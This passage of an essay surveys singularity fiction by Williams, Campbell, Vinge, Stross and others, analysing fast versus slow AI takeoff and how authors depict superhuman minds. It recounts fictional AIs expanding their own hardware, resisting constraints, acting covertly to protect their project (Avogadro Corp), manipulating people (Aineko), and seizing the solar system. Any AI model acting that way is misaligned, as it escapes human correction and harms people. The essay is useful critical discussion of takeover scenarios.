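Roger Williams wrote *The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect* in 1994 and published it online in 2002. Its central character, Lawrence, has spent ten years building computers that can hold a conversation. The computers obey the Three Laws of Robotics, which Williams borrowed from Isaac Asimov's stories. The First Law forbids a robot to harm a human or, by doing nothing, to let one come to harm. It overrides the other two, which require the robot to obey people and to protect itself.

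A company called ChipTec has discovered that its chips can signal to each other faster than light. It offers Lawrence enough of them to build a far larger machine, Prime Intellect, and then promotes the machine heavily. Prime Intellect appears on talk shows and becomes known for its impression of the television character Max Headroom. Military officials want a version that will kill, but Lawrence refuses to remove the Laws. ChipTec, which has spent $126 million, moves to close the project within two months.

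Prime Intellect looks for something useful enough to save itself and Lawrence's job. He shows it ChipTec's confidential test data, and in less than a minute it works out a new physics that lets it move matter at will. It explores the neighbourhood and finds a hospital where a 106-year-old woman, Caroline, is dying of a morphine overdose. The First Law compels it to save her, but it needs more computing power to understand what is wrong, so it turns a rejected silicon crystal into a machine nearly ten times as powerful as itself. Filling the crystal with circuits takes almost fifteen minutes, and testing takes another five.

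Lawrence notices early enough to act. He first tries adding rules, and Prime Intellect accepts one against altering people without their permission and another against reading their minds. It rejects a rule against changing people's surroundings without permission, because that would conflict with saving Caroline. Lawrence could still trip the circuit breakers in the basement, and he thinks there is a good chance this would work, but he cannot bring himself to destroy his life's work. An officer calls in a nuclear strike soon afterwards, but Prime Intellect has already replaced every radioactive atom on Earth with a harmless one.

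In a later essay, *Prime Intellect and the Singularity*, Williams blames Lawrence for letting the machine get out of control when he might have stopped it. He also faults the design, since the Laws deal with people's immediate wishes and give the machine no wider ethics. Prime Intellect never rebels, but it rewrites the workings of the universe and houses humanity in a simulated world where it prevents people from dying. Caroline and Lawrence eventually get it to undo this, and the two end up alone on an Earth with almost no trace of civilization. Williams suggests in the essay that this Earth might be another simulation, in which case Prime Intellect is still looking after them.

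### A forerunner from 1932

Stories about machines that build better machines are much older than these novels. In *The Last Evolution*, John W. Campbell (1932) combined a very gradual change with a very sudden one. By 2538, people have spent six centuries developing intelligent machines, which do all the necessary work. The human population has fallen from nearly ten billion to two million, and most people fill their time with games. Humans and machines still do science together and are on good terms.

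Then aliens arrive with a ray that kills every living thing it touches but doesn't harm machines. The machines pool their knowledge and build a new thinking machine, F-1, in a day. Acting on a human scientist's hunch about hydrogen, F-1 builds a smaller and better machine, F-2, and burns itself out in the process. F-2 later makes a mind out of pure energy, but it turns on its maker at once and F-2 has to destroy it. A second attempt produces a friendly one, which frightens the aliens into leaving. Boing Boing's *In 1932, John W. Campbell imagined machines outliving humanity* (2026) places the machines' evolution in a single night, but in the story it takes at least two, with a battle in between.

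Campbell described the loop in Good's argument 33 years before Good did, including the risk that a machine might lose control of its successor. In his story, the aliens, not the machines, are responsible for the end of humanity. They kill everyone except two scientists, whom the machines shield and who die later. No one tries to stop the machines from improving, because the people who understand what is happening are asking them to do it. By Vinge's standard, the last few days are a hard takeoff, although people had six centuries of plain warning that machines were taking over the work.

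### What sets off the change

In 2005, Vinge suggested three triggers: an innocent experiment, a marketing success and an arms race. "Blood Music" is closest to the experiment, but Ulam is hardly innocent, since he breaks his employer's rules and then smuggles the cells out. Campbell's story is closest to the arms race, except that the war has already started and only one side has intelligent machines.

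The other two novels mix the causes. In *A Fire Upon the Deep*, the researchers run their experiment for money and believe it is safe. In his working notes, which accompany the annotated edition, Vinge mentions a "war version", apparently a draft with a military motive, and worries that the published motive would seem to condemn the pursuit of wealth. He may therefore have changed the motive but kept the takeoff, in which case its speed did not depend on why people started it.

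In Williams's novel, ChipTec wants a product and the military wants a weapon, and both put pressure on Lawrence, but neither intends what happens. Prime Intellect makes its discovery to keep the project alive, and it expands its own hardware to save a patient. Such a large machine exists because of commercial success, but it grows so fast because of the First Law. Vinge's list does not cover this second cause, a safety rule that works as its designer intended and still leads to a runaway.

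A threat also speeds up events in all three novels. Genetron's order leads Ulam to inject himself, ChipTec's deadline leads Prime Intellect to its new physics, and the attempted escape leads the Power to finish early. The *Terminator* films use a similar trigger when people try to switch off their military AI. This makes for good drama because the characters' efforts to prevent the disaster bring it on. It also suggests that trying to shut a system down late can be worse than not trying at all, but a few invented examples can't support that claim. In Williams's novel, cutting the power might well have worked if Lawrence had done it immediately.

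Each of these takeoffs has some precursors, although Vinge's definition calls for none. Ulam's cells can already think a little, and some of the researchers are packing their children onto a ship. Prime Intellect is already famous when it becomes dangerous, but the publicity does not alert viewers, because they see an entertaining machine that obeys reassuring laws. To the general public, each change would still seem to come without warning.

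### Whether the speed rests on an argument

The best argument for taking the speed seriously is that each author removes a step that would slow a real takeoff. J. Storrs Hall and Max More thought a new AI would still depend on the outside economy. Bear avoids this dependence by using living cells, which build themselves. Williams gives his machine direct control of matter, and Campbell's machines make metal out of air. In Vinge's prologue, an earlier civilization or mind has already done the research, so the Power only has to be rebuilt from stored instructions. Given any of these assumptions, very fast change is a reasonable consequence.

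Bear's assumption is the most realistic, because cells do copy themselves without factories. Starting from a single cell, 45 doublings produce about 35 trillion, roughly the number in a human body. This would take 15 days if the cells divided every eight hours, or 15 hours if they divided every 20 minutes, as some bacteria can. A biological change could therefore spread through a person's body in days, if the cells had enough food. But exponential growth in the number of cells doesn't explain why they become more intelligent, so Bear has to assume that many simple cells working together add up to a superior mind.

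Vinge and Williams also include some delays. After a few seconds of explosive growth, the Power needs minutes and hours to build ships and communication systems, which feels like a very long time to a mind that fast. Prime Intellect can't help Caroline further until it has more hardware. These details show that both writers had thought about what fast minds would have to wait for. They make the stories more convincing, but they don't make the underlying assumptions more likely. Williams's plot, in particular, depends almost entirely on new physics, without which a superintelligence would have to order its chips from a factory.

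Speed also served the plot, by Williams's own account. In *Technical Background*, he recalls that the step from the faster-than-light chips to control of the universe took "a couple of thousand years" in his original outline of 1982. He compressed this into an afternoon's work in the novel. He adds that he does not find the story's depiction of AI development very realistic but needed it for several plot points. He thinks real machines of this kind would have to learn through something like a childhood, which would take longer than switching on a finished program.

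The quick takeoff in Roger Williams's *The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect* lets Lawrence make the choice alone in an afternoon and regret it for the rest of the book, whereas over two thousand years many people and institutions would share the responsibility. It also brings Williams sooner to the part that interests him. He describes the novel as really about people, and he wants to show how they live once a machine has solved all their problems.

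Vinge's notes suggest that he adjusted his timetable in a similar way. In one, he flags a problem in a new version of the prologue, where the refugee ship now leaves just as the Power is born. In another, he asks whether a three-second delay is consistent with the rest of the scene. He seems to have been checking continuity and suspense, and the notes contain no calculation of how fast such a mind could grow. He probably chose the exact number of seconds to suit the story, but he also argued outside his fiction that a hard takeoff was plausible, even likely.

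A sudden singularity can also make a novel harder to write. Kirkus Reviews praised Bear's short story but called the novel "woefully ragged and aimless". That is one reviewer's opinion, but human characters do have little left to do once a superior mind has taken over. Vinge avoids this problem by letting a ship escape, and Williams by making the aftermath his main subject. Charles Stross's *Accelerando* spreads the change over years, so it can follow its characters through it.

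These books help readers work out what a takeoff lasting hours would require, but they are not evidence that one will happen. Williams doubts that a real machine would find powers like those he gave Prime Intellect, because even a superintelligence cannot use physical effects that do not exist. In his later essay, he says a real singularity would very likely level off well short of those powers, with machines that still make mistakes.

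## Novels of the gradual singularity

In Charles Stross's *Accelerando* (2005), a transformation that Prime Intellect completes in an afternoon takes about seventy years. Stross, a British science fiction writer, first published the book as nine stories in *Asimov's Science Fiction* magazine between June 2001 and December 2004. He named its three parts "Slow Takeoff", "Point of Inflexion" and "Singularity". It was the only novel Vinge cited for a soft takeoff, and The American Interest's *Humanity 2.0* (2007) calls it the quintessential novel of the singularity genre.

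### Three generations of one family

Manfred Macx, the first of the three main characters, makes a living by giving his ideas away. He signs his patents over to a foundation that lets anyone use them, and grateful clients provide his hotel room, travel and clothes. About a third of his inventions are legal, a third are illegal, and the rest will become illegal as soon as legislators notice them. In the same chapter, the companies left over from a broken-up Microsoft have automated their legal work. They create and trade subsidiaries so quickly that the companies no longer exist by the time tax demands arrive, though the same staff still write the same software in the same offices.

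Uploading begins when researchers in San Diego copy the nervous systems of lobsters into computers. The copies escape onto the internet, and Manfred arranges their freedom in return for help running a factory in orbit. The lobsters also insist on being transmitted out of the solar system. Years later, a friend of Manfred's daughter remarks that nobody can blame them for wanting to leave, given what has happened there since.

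That daughter, Amber, grows up with brain implants and does half her thinking on processors outside her skull. In her early teens she gets away from her mother by joining a mission to Jupiter, where self-expanding factories on the moons make her the ruler of a small state. In the 2040s she sends a starship the size of a drink can to an alien communications device. The ship carries sixty-three uploaded people, including a copy of Amber, while most of the originals carry on with their lives at home.

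While the ship is away, humans lose their place as the dominant species. The immediate cause is an attack by self-aware corporations, which grew out of business law combined with brain-like computing. Mercury and then Venus are dismantled to supply material for a cloud of tiny solar-powered computers around the Sun. Stross calls matter rebuilt for computing "computronium". The finished cloud would be a Matrioshka brain, a set of computing shells nested like Russian dolls.

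Sirhan belongs to the third generation. His mother is another version of Amber, according to Kirkus Reviews, and HiLobrow's *HADRON AGE SF (42)* places his home in a habitat floating in Saturn's upper atmosphere. By his time, most wealth circulates in a system called Economics 2.0, which nobody can really join without "dehumanizing cognitive surgery". Food and housing on Saturn are free. A leaflet warns new arrivals that they probably have no employable skills. It also says the law forbids forming a limited liability company, about seventy years after the Microsoft companies began staying ahead of the tax office.

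In Charles Stross's *Accelerando*, people on Saturn call the newest minds the Vile Offspring. Everyone who understands the situation is trying to get away before the Vile Offspring recycle Earth, and Earth is gone by the last chapter.

### A shortage of matter

Computing in *Accelerando* grows faster and faster at first. Around 2020, the number of microprocessors doubles every fourteen months. In the 2030s it doubles every twenty million seconds, which is less than eight months. If the doubling time had kept shrinking, the change would soon have become sudden.

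Stross slows the singularity by making his machines run out of material. Once they have used the matter within easy reach, computing power can't rise much further until a planet is dismantled. His narrator estimates that Jupiter would take centuries even with all the Sun's energy. That is physically plausible, since pulling Jupiter apart against its own gravity would take at least 2 × 10^36 joules, the Sun's entire output for about 170 years. Mercury would need little more than an hour's output, so it makes sense to dismantle the small inner planets first. Unlike the novelists of the sudden singularity, Stross mostly keeps to the physical limits set by mass, energy and the speed of light.

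However, the change is gradual only in calendar time. In the 2050s, some uploaded people have experienced little time since 2049, while others think so fast that they have already lived through nearly a million years. A decade is long enough for an ordinary person to get used to the situation, but these faster minds can live through a whole history of their own in that time.

The LessWrong post *Accelerando as a “Slow, Reasonably Nice Takeoff” Story* treats the novel as a detailed picture of a slow takeoff because of the pace of change and because no single system seizes control. Many powers hold each other in check, and something like an economy continues for decades. The poster considers the story unrealistically optimistic, but close to the best future that is plausible if nobody builds a friendly superintelligence strong enough to impose permanent safeguards.

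### Four dates for one event

An early chapter sets the threshold for the singularity at one million instructions per second of computing power for every gram of matter in the solar system. The narrator explains that predicting progress beyond this point becomes meaningless. The solar system passes the threshold in the 2030s, but people still disagree about whether a singularity has happened.

In the 2040s, a journalist aboard the starship asks the crew when it took place. Stross has three of them offer four answers:

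- Pierre first says four years ago, when the crew became software and the voyage began.
- Su Ang says the 2010s, when Manfred freed the lobsters.
- Boris says it hasn't happened, because a singularity would mean an infinite rate of change.
- Pierre then changes his answer to 6 June 1969, which he gives as the date of the first internet connection. (The real one came that October.)

None of them mentions the threshold. A bulletin from the 2080s is dated "singularity plus one gigasecond", or about 32 years, which would put the singularity around 2050. But according to the same bulletin, nobody is sure when it happened, or even if it did.

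Vinge's definition of a soft takeoff allows for this kind of dispute. Anyone who had planned to resist once the singularity began would have had trouble knowing when to act, because people never agreed on when it started.

### Plenty of objections

People in *Accelerando* object all the time, but most of their disputes concern a particular moon or fortune. Greenpeace sends squatters to occupy two asteroids, and environmental protesters oppose Amber's plan to lower a small moon of Jupiter. National governments mainly want a share of the profits. Amber faces so many lawsuits that they begin to work like economic sanctions. She answers them with trial by combat, revived from medieval Scots law, and her two hundred gigawatts of lasers deter anyone from using force.

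Billions of people also refuse to upload. This keeps them human for a while, but it doesn't stop others from uploading or corporations from taking planets apart.

The best time to act is probably the 2010s, when the automated companies still depend on people a court can reach. By the 2050s, no court can enforce a ruling against them. But most people gain from the change for about forty years before the losses become obvious, and by then they can do little about them. In the 2040s, the developed world treats intelligence and long life as basic rights, and even the poorest places feel some benefit. Satellites stop most of the missiles in a nuclear war between India and Pakistan, and the World Health Organization contains outbreaks of self-copying machines.

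### Before the change

Vinge's *Rainbows End* (2006) is set in San Diego in about 2025. Robert Gu, a famous poet, has recovered from Alzheimer's disease thanks to a new treatment. He has to go back to school to learn to use the wearable computers that everyone else uses without thinking. Medicine can make some old people young again but does nothing for others, so Gu has been very lucky.

In Vernor Vinge's *Rainbows End*, Robert Gu joins a protest against a project that shreds a university library's books in order to scan them. A senior Indian intelligence official is secretly developing a way to control what people believe, because he thinks nothing else will stop terrorists from using weapons that get cheaper every year. An online figure called Rabbit helps the official and then becomes a danger to him. Rabbit may be an artificial intelligence, but Vinge never settles the question, and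 the characters can't tell whether the first greater-than-human mind has already arrived.

The gradual change in *Rainbows End* might even be the beginning of a sudden one. Its characters live among huge numbers of small networked devices. Vinge had used the same setting in a shorter work, "Fast Times at Fairmont High", which he listed in his 2005 talk as an illustration of fine-grained distributed systems. In 1998 he had ranked a very hard takeoff through such systems as the most likely outcome, so the novel's characters would not necessarily get decades to adapt.

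David Marusek's *Counting Heads* (2005) also stops before the takeoff. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction groups it with works in which characters feel the stress of an approaching singularity that is never shown, and treats this as a way for authors to avoid describing the indescribable. The main story takes place in 2134. Artificial intelligences and human clones do most of the work, and the rich can live for centuries. The economy no longer needs most of the fifteen billion people on Earth, and some of the rich would like them to leave the planet.

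It is clear who has gained in Marusek's world. The others lost their economic importance one job at a time, so it is harder to find a date when they should have objected. Their losses don't depend on a runaway superintelligence, so people debating how fast the singularity will happen could overlook them altogether.

### Hertling's twenty years

William Hertling, who replied to Naam's argument that the singularity was far off, has written four novels set about ten years apart. In the first, *Avogadro Corp* (2011), a programmer builds software that rewrites people's emails to make them more persuasive. When his employer threatens to cancel the project, he secretly tells the software to protect it, and it starts sending emails of its own. The trigger resembles the one in Williams's novel, but Hertling's machine has to work through people and can't rearrange matter.

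In the later books, people and AIs live side by side, and an AI gains power only by earning a good reputation. The arrangement breaks down in the fourth novel, *The Turing Exception* (2015), after a nanotechnology disaster destroys Miami. Each book contains a sudden crisis, but the series covers decades, so people have time to design institutions for living with AI, and those institutions work for years before they fail.

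In his reply to Naam, Hertling also gives his own account of a soft takeoff. He imagines a first human-level AI that needs 10,000 computers. To improve itself, it tests 1,000 ideas, each taking 12 hours of training and checking. It can't test many ideas at once because it already fills the available machines, so one round of improvement takes 12,000 hours, or about 1.4 years.

Cheaper hardware then advances AI faster than self-improvement can. If computing power doubles every 18 months, the same AI needs only 100 computers after ten years and one after twenty. Within two decades, one AI has become a population of AIs. Hertling rejected a hard takeoff, but he still expected this future to be unknowable and probably beyond human control.

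The weak point is Hertling's assumption that the first such AI would use nearly all the available hardware. If Chan and colleagues are even roughly right that one company could already run 20 million artificial researchers, the population could appear almost as soon as its first member, and most of his twenty years would disappear.

### Whether gradual means safe

Vinge hoped that intelligence amplification and the internet would give people some control over a slow transition. In a 2008 interview published in *Remembering Vernor Vinge* (Orban, 2024), he added that people who became more intelligent along the way might not find the future incomprehensible. He recalled Moravec telling him in 1982, "I intend to ride that curve."

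*Accelerando* includes both of these safeguards, and neither works. Most people increase their intelligence, but the narrator observes that this doesn't make them behave more rationally. Waves of religious and ideological attacks leave much of the internet unusable. Amber keeps up with the accelerating change for decades, more successfully than almost anyone, but still ends up a refugee. People who want to keep up with Economics 2.0 and stay in control have to give up being recognizably human.

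Vinge saw part of this danger when he told Orban that one section of society might absorb immense changes and move away from the rest. He found the idea unsettling but not necessarily disastrous, because he thought these people would probably be kinder than most past elites. In Stross's *Accelerando*, the new elite consists largely of corporations and their descendants, whose origins give them no reason to be kind. Vinge did not include the novel among his grounds for hope in 2005.

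Some of Stross's characters have time to escape, first to Saturn and later to a brown dwarf, a dim failed star about three light-years away. Bear's and Campbell's characters have almost no chance to flee. Stross's refugees are safe only because the superior minds don't follow them. Those minds think so fast that they want to stay near the Sun, where communication is quick. An expedition to another star would take so long that their economy would have changed completely before it arrived.

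The LessWrong poster doubts that this protection would last, because a single expansionist group could take all the matter within reach. One commenter adds that even minds that care only about the next moment might invest in a distant star. They could trade a chain of contracts, each valuable because of the next, with the last giving ownership of the star. If either is right, the slow takeoff would still leave no human survivors, but it would take longer.

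These novels cannot establish how likely a slow disaster is, because novelists need trouble and a gradual transition that went well would make a dull plot. They do show that a disaster can unfold slowly without any step seeming absurd, which refutes the idea that gradual change is inherently safe. In *Accelerando*, *Counting Heads* and Hertling's account, the danger comes from people losing their bargaining power, which can happen at any speed.

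### What Stross made of it later

Stross thinks many readers have misunderstood his ending. Replying to the LessWrong post in 2025, he called the book "a lot less optimistic" than the poster had assumed. Its narrator is Aineko, the family's robot cat, actually a superhuman AI that has learned to manipulate people by looking like a pet. He said that the people in the final chapter are simulations Aineko runs for its own purposes, and that most of humanity is dead by chapter 8. In May 2026, posting on the forum Hacker News as cstross, he said the entire species is extinct by the end.

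The poster admitted to missing or forgetting this, which is easy to do because the last chapter describes a thriving human settlement whose inhabitants would be mostly recognizable to their grandparents. Even on the more hopeful reading, though, humanity has lost Earth and lives in the spaces between minds it can't understand.

His opinion of the singularity has become harsher. HiLobrow quotes him telling an interviewer, when *Accelerando* came out, that mature nanotechnology by the late twenty-first century could be taken "as a given" and that he saw no real practical obstacle to connecting brains to computers. Later, in *Three arguments against the singularity*, he summarized his position as "Santa Claus doesn't exist" and complained that the novel's readers kept writing to him as if he were a zealous believer.

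By 2025 Stross regarded belief in the singularity as Christianity rebuilt by people who thought they had left it behind. Boris says much the same aboard the starship in the novel, so the suspicion is at least that old. Stross also denied that current AI was real intelligence and was "pretty certain" that the investment bubble would burst within months, but it had not burst a year later. That failed forecast concerns the stock market and timing more than his religious comparison, but it is a reason not to treat him as an authority on AI just because he once imagined it vividly.

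Scholars disagree about what *Accelerando* encourages readers to believe. *There and Back Again*, an article on religion and science fiction, argues that the novel makes radical hopes such as immortality through uploading seem normal and so encourages belief in them. By contrast, Stephens (2015) argues in *The Technological Singularity* that Stross and similar writers treat the singularity as a flexible metaphor for examining capitalism, not as something bound to happen. Both arguments rest on interpretation of the texts, and readers could easily take either lesson from the same book.

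Some readers seem to have taken the novels' warnings as goals. A commenter on LessWrong recalled people in the 2000s who read *Accelerando* and *A Fire Upon the Deep* and wanted to build what the books warned about. The commenter called this building the "Torment Nexus", after a joke about a company that proudly creates something a novelist invented as a warning. The commenter also suspected that such readers were one reason Charles Stross, who wrote *Accelerando*, stopped writing books like it. In a 2023 talk, Stross complained that technology billionaires were treating the science fiction of their youth as a plan, although its writers were mostly trying to entertain people and earn a living.

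## How stories portray minds beyond the human

Writers can say that a character is a thousand times cleverer than people are, but they can't work out what such a character would do next. Aineko, the robot cat that narrates *Accelerando*, is far more intelligent than the book's human characters, but a human author came up with everything it tells the reader. In his 1993 essay, Vinge wrote that hard science fiction writers had begun to feel "an opaque wall across the future". They had once been able to place unknowable beings millions of years ahead, but their most careful extrapolations now led to such beings soon, before people had built even an interplanetary empire.

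### The story nobody could write

Vinge faced this problem in 1962, his last year of high school, when he wanted to write about the first man with a direct link between his mind and a computer. In an introduction reprinted in Barnes & Noble's *The Collected Stories of Vernor Vinge*, he recalls that his younger sister found the plot dull except for the part about a chimpanzee. So he wrote about the chimpanzee and saved the human hero for a later, more important story. John W. Campbell, who had written "The Last Evolution" three decades earlier and now edited *Analog*, published "Bookworm, Run!" in 1966.

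The chimpanzee, Norman Simmons, is linked to a computer that holds all the United States government's information, secret or not. He gets top marks at school, but he can't control what he remembers. When he needs the password for a hidden door, a secret report on the mathematics of passwords fills his mind instead. He can recall the instructions for flying the light aircraft he steals, but he climbs too steeply and stalls it. Readers can follow him easily because the link has raised him roughly to the level of a bright, frightened child.

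A human with the same link would start well above that level. Vinge proposed a story about such a person, presumably the sequel he had been saving or something close to it. Campbell replied, "Sorry — you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else," according to Vinge's own account in his story collection, which the Lifeboat Foundation quotes. Vinge came to much the same view. Leggiere (1998), in *True Names...And Other Dangers*, quotes his later remark that straightforward extrapolation had left him "precipitated over an abyss". He thought the best a writer could do was to "creep up on the Singularity and hang ten on its edge", a surfing term for riding with all ten toes over the front of the board.

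Campbell's rule has an exception, based on a distinction in Vinge's 1993 essay. Vinge called a mind weakly superhuman if it thinks as a person does but much faster, and strongly superhuman if it differs in more than speed. An author can imitate the weak kind by taking more time. A mind running a million times faster than a human one does more than eleven days of human thinking in a second, so a novelist can match its one-second reply by working on it for that long. Extra time doesn't help with the strong kind. Vinge asked readers to imagine a dog's mind running at very high speed and to consider whether a thousand years of dog life would produce any human insight.

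Novels of the sudden singularity time their machines in minutes and seconds, perhaps because authors can put a number on speed. Vinge's Power and Williams's Prime Intellect impress readers largely by how fast they work. Readers may conclude that a superintelligence is above all a very fast thinker, when the author emphasized speed only because there was no other way to show its superiority.

Vinge once described an amplified mind from the inside, in "True Names" (1981). A hacker called Mr. Slippery fights a hostile AI for control of a worldwide computer network, and his mind grows as he takes over more machines. His old human self becomes "an insect wandering in the cathedral his mind had become". The image conveys the larger mind's size but none of its thoughts.

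### Keeping greater minds out of sight

Most authors arrange the story so that they never have to portray a superhuman mind. Vinge told Jayme Lynn Blaschke in a 2003 interview that readers of hard science fiction can often see where an author has added something to keep the setting intelligible. He called his own addition, the zones of *A Fire Upon the Deep*, "a very tunable restriction on progress". He admitted to io9 that the zones rest on an essentially magical assumption. He also mentioned a cruder method, a disaster big enough to send people back to a lower level of technology.

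Another approach is to follow the animals or people who gain least. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction gives Poul Anderson's *Brain Wave* (1954) and Daniel Keyes's "Flowers for Algernon" (1959) as examples. In Anderson's novel, every brain on Earth improves, and a farmhand with a learning disability rises to about the old human average, so he sees the new world much as a reader would. Keyes's narrator, Charlie Gordon, also has a learning disability until an operation makes him a genius, but the effect wears off. He tells the story in progress reports, whose spelling and grammar improve and then deteriorate. Keyes can make the change convincing because much of it takes place at or below the reader's level.

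Charles Stross's *Singularity Sky* (2003) is set long after a singularity in which an AI called the Eschaton came into being and scattered much of humanity across the galaxy without asking. In the novel, a travelling civilization called the Festival drops telephones from the sky onto a backward colony. Anyone who picks one up can ask for almost anything in exchange for a story or a new idea, and the colony's old order collapses within weeks. Stross can describe this small, sudden singularity in detail because he shows it through people who are still human, while the Eschaton stays in the background.

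In Frank Herbert's *Dune* (1965), people have banned thinking machines after a revolt called the Butlerian Jihad. The name alludes to Samuel Butler, who wrote the satire *Erewhon* (1872). Stephens explains that the people in Butler's book give up advanced technology because it might surpass them. The ban in *Dune* lets Herbert write about human rulers and soldiers thousands of years from now. It partly avoids Vinge's objection that competition would defeat any ban, because it is a religious commandment shared by rivals throughout the empire.

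These devices also leave out the transition. A reader of *Dune* or *Singularity Sky* learns that something enormous happened long ago, but gets little idea of what it was like to live through it or how much warning people had.

### Fifty million years late

Vinge's *Marooned in Realtime* (1986) also skips the event, but makes the missing years a mystery. It is a sequel to *The Peace War*, and both books depend on "bobbles", impenetrable spherical force fields inside which time stops. Someone whose bobble lasts a thousand years comes out without having aged, which Kirkus Reviews describes as a one-way trip into the future.

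People enter bobbles for different reasons. A criminal trapped the hero, a policeman named Wil Brierson, in one, according to *Vernor Vinge's Marooned in Realtime* (2009), a review by the novelist Jo Walton. The Libertarian Futurist Society (1987) describes the president of New Mexico, which has the last government on Earth by the end of the book's twenty-first century. That government survives as a kind of amusement park where tourists pay taxes and vote. The president feels that nobody respects him, so he and some followers jump 500 years ahead, where they find no one. Other travellers who come out after about 2250 find the cities empty and in ruins.

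Some of these people band together and keep jumping forward until the remaining long-term bobbles have burst, hoping to collect enough humans for a lasting community. By then, fifty million years have passed. The continents have moved, new animals have evolved and no trace of civilization is left. Then someone murders Marta, one of the settlement's leaders, by stranding her outside when everyone else jumps ahead. She lives out her life alone on the planet. In a post for Reactor (2008), Walton wrote that Marta's journal was the reason she reread the book.

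Brierson has to find the murderer, and as he investigates he hears everyone's theory about what happened to the rest of humanity. Some of the survivors blame ecological collapse, nuclear war or an alien attack. Stephens reads Vinge as dismissing all of these because humans are too resilient for such disasters to wipe them out.

Two astronauts, Della Lu and Tunc Blumenthal, believe that humanity became something else. In this argument, progress had grown exponentially by almost every measure for two thousand years. By 2200, people could increase human intelligence itself. By the middle of that century, they could probably have achieved any goal they could state clearly and without contradiction. Fifty years later, they would still have had goals, but earlier humans could not have understood them. On this view, it is absurd to call what happened "the Extinction".

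The argument shows what people might have become able to do, but not what they did with that ability. A civilization that can achieve any goal can also destroy itself, so the same curve is compatible with a final war. Vinge never settles which happened, though he seems to favour the astronauts' view, and the Encyclopedia of Science Fiction also takes the novel to imply that humanity transcended. He leaves the speed open too. People were still recognizably human around 2200 and had vanished later in the same century, but none of the characters saw the last step, so it could have taken an afternoon or several decades.

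### Copies, packs and those who stay human

In the 1993 essay, Vinge expected strongly superhuman minds to communicate far faster than speech allows and to copy and merge parts of themselves. He found this stranger than greater intelligence alone, because people usually think of a self as single and separate.

Stories about uploading show how hard it is to say whether a copy is the same person as the original. In *Accelerando*, the Amber who left on the starship returns and meets Sirhan, the grown son of the Amber who stayed behind. He is her child in one sense but not in another. Both Ambers remember the same childhood, so each has a good claim to be the girl who grew up on the way to Jupiter. But they have led separate lives since the copying, so they are two people, and one girl can't be identical to both. An author can hide the problem by destroying the original, but this changes nothing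 about the copy.

In Greg Egan's story "Learning to Be Me" (1990), people carry a small computer in their heads that learns to imitate the brain exactly. As adults, they have surgeons remove the brain and let the computer take over, which they regard as a way to live forever. Shortly before his operation, the narrator finds that his thoughts no longer control his body. He realizes that he is the computer and that his thoughts have diverged from the brain's. The surgeons go ahead, and he gains control of the body. The brain's owner has presumably died, but nobody else notices any difference.

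Vinge thought that a mind that lived forever without growing in capacity would, after a few thousand years, resemble "a repeating tape loop" more than a person. A mind that kept growing might eventually feel little connection with the person who had originally wanted to live forever. Della Lu in *Marooned in Realtime* is a modest example. She has spent thousands of years exploring space, mostly alone, and has to relearn how to behave around other humans when she rejoins them.

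Vinge portrayed merged minds through the Tines, the aliens of *A Fire Upon the Deep*. Each Tine is a pack of animals that together make up one person. In Publishers Weekly's *After Singularity, Chop Wood, Carry Water* (2011), he explained that the members share thoughts by ultrasound, and he compared the trouble a pack has in absorbing a new member to human problems with sex and family. In Locus' *Vernor Vinge* (2008), he said that an idiom such as "I'm a little bit hungry" means something new for a pack, so he had to make clear when he meant an idiom literally. The Tines are only about as intelligent as humans, so Vinge can write their thoughts without facing Campbell's objection.

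The Tines also fit the essay's suggestion that the speed of a connection might determine where one self ends and another begins. The parts of a human brain exchange far more information than two people can by talking. If two people could share thoughts as fully, there would be less reason to count them as two. Among the Tines, thoughts pass freely within a pack, while separate packs have to talk. Vinge expected matters to become more complicated once the Tines used electronics to extend the range of their thoughts.

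The fate of people who decline all this depends on the greater minds. In Vinge's best case, the superhumans treat unaltered people kindly and perhaps let them believe they are still in charge. In his worst, minds of roughly human ability survive as components of larger systems, some so single-minded that people today would put them in a mental hospital. He compared the relationship to the various ways humans treat animals. "Bookworm, Run!" reverses this relationship. Ordinary humans still have the power, and Norman, the newly intelligent animal, runs away because he expects them to kill him if they catch him.

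### The quarrel over science fiction

Walton admired *Marooned in Realtime* but came to dislike its influence. In her 2008 post, she complained that faith in the singularity was "inhibiting SF" because authors felt they had to write about people who were by definition beyond comprehension, or else explain why no singularity had occurred. She credited Stross with calling the singularity "the turd in the punchbowl" of writing about the future. She missed stories with aliens, spaceships and technology better than today's but still imaginable.

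According to io9's *Can You Still Write Science Fiction Set In The Future?*, Walton compared Vinge's work under this constraint to writing sonnets, which could be excellent, though nobody would want every poem to be one. Walton made the comparison at a panel at Worldcon, an annual science fiction convention. Sue Lange, who wrote *We, Robots*, felt the constraint more personally. In *The Singularity Trap* (2008), she wrote that she could no longer think about growing fruit or riding a horse without connecting it to the singularity.

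Stephens reads the singularity in these novels as a metaphor and rejects the description of it as a "genre-killer". He argues that it gave Stross, Cory Doctorow, Ken MacLeod and Rudy Rucker a way to explore the hopes and anxieties of the early twenty-first century. Doctorow made a similar case in Boing Boing's *The Singularity won't be heaven* (2010), replying to the writer Annalee Newitz. She had objected that the singularity assumes technology will solve problems and ignores the new ones it will create. Doctorow accepted that this might be true of believers in the singularity but denied that it was true of the fiction. He cited *Rainbows End* and Rucker's *Postsingular* as novels about problems hidden inside the solutions.

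The two sides are partly answering different questions. Stephens and Doctorow show that the idea led to interesting fiction. Walton never denied this in Vinge's case, but she complains that the idea crowded out another kind of fiction. According to a review in the Los Angeles Review of Books, a scholar remarked in 2011 that science fiction seemed obsessed with steampunk, slipstream and the singularity. This supports both sides, since an obsession produces books but leaves less room for other kinds. Walton's own evidence is slight. She asked online for recent books of the kind she liked, and only one recommendation was new to her. Settling the question would require counting the novels of each kind from before and after the idea spread.

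Some of the difficulty comes from the pace of real events, which would trouble writers of near-future fiction even if nobody had ever thought of the singularity. Vinge told Salon (1999) that in the early 1960s a writer could easily have ideas that stayed ahead of events for twenty or thirty years, but that it had become very hard to keep up. *Rainbows End* took him about five years, and while he was writing it he learned that Google was already digitizing books. He had to adjust his plot about a library and added a conversation in which one character thinks people have already done this and another explains the difference.

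Walton also told the Worldcon panel that the singularity would never happen and that there had been no real progress towards it. The second claim has held up poorly now that AI plays a role in AI research. Her literary complaint doesn't depend on that claim. The more likely a singularity seems, the harder it is to write the spaceship stories she misses without explaining why the people in them are still human.

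## What popular films show about the speed of AI

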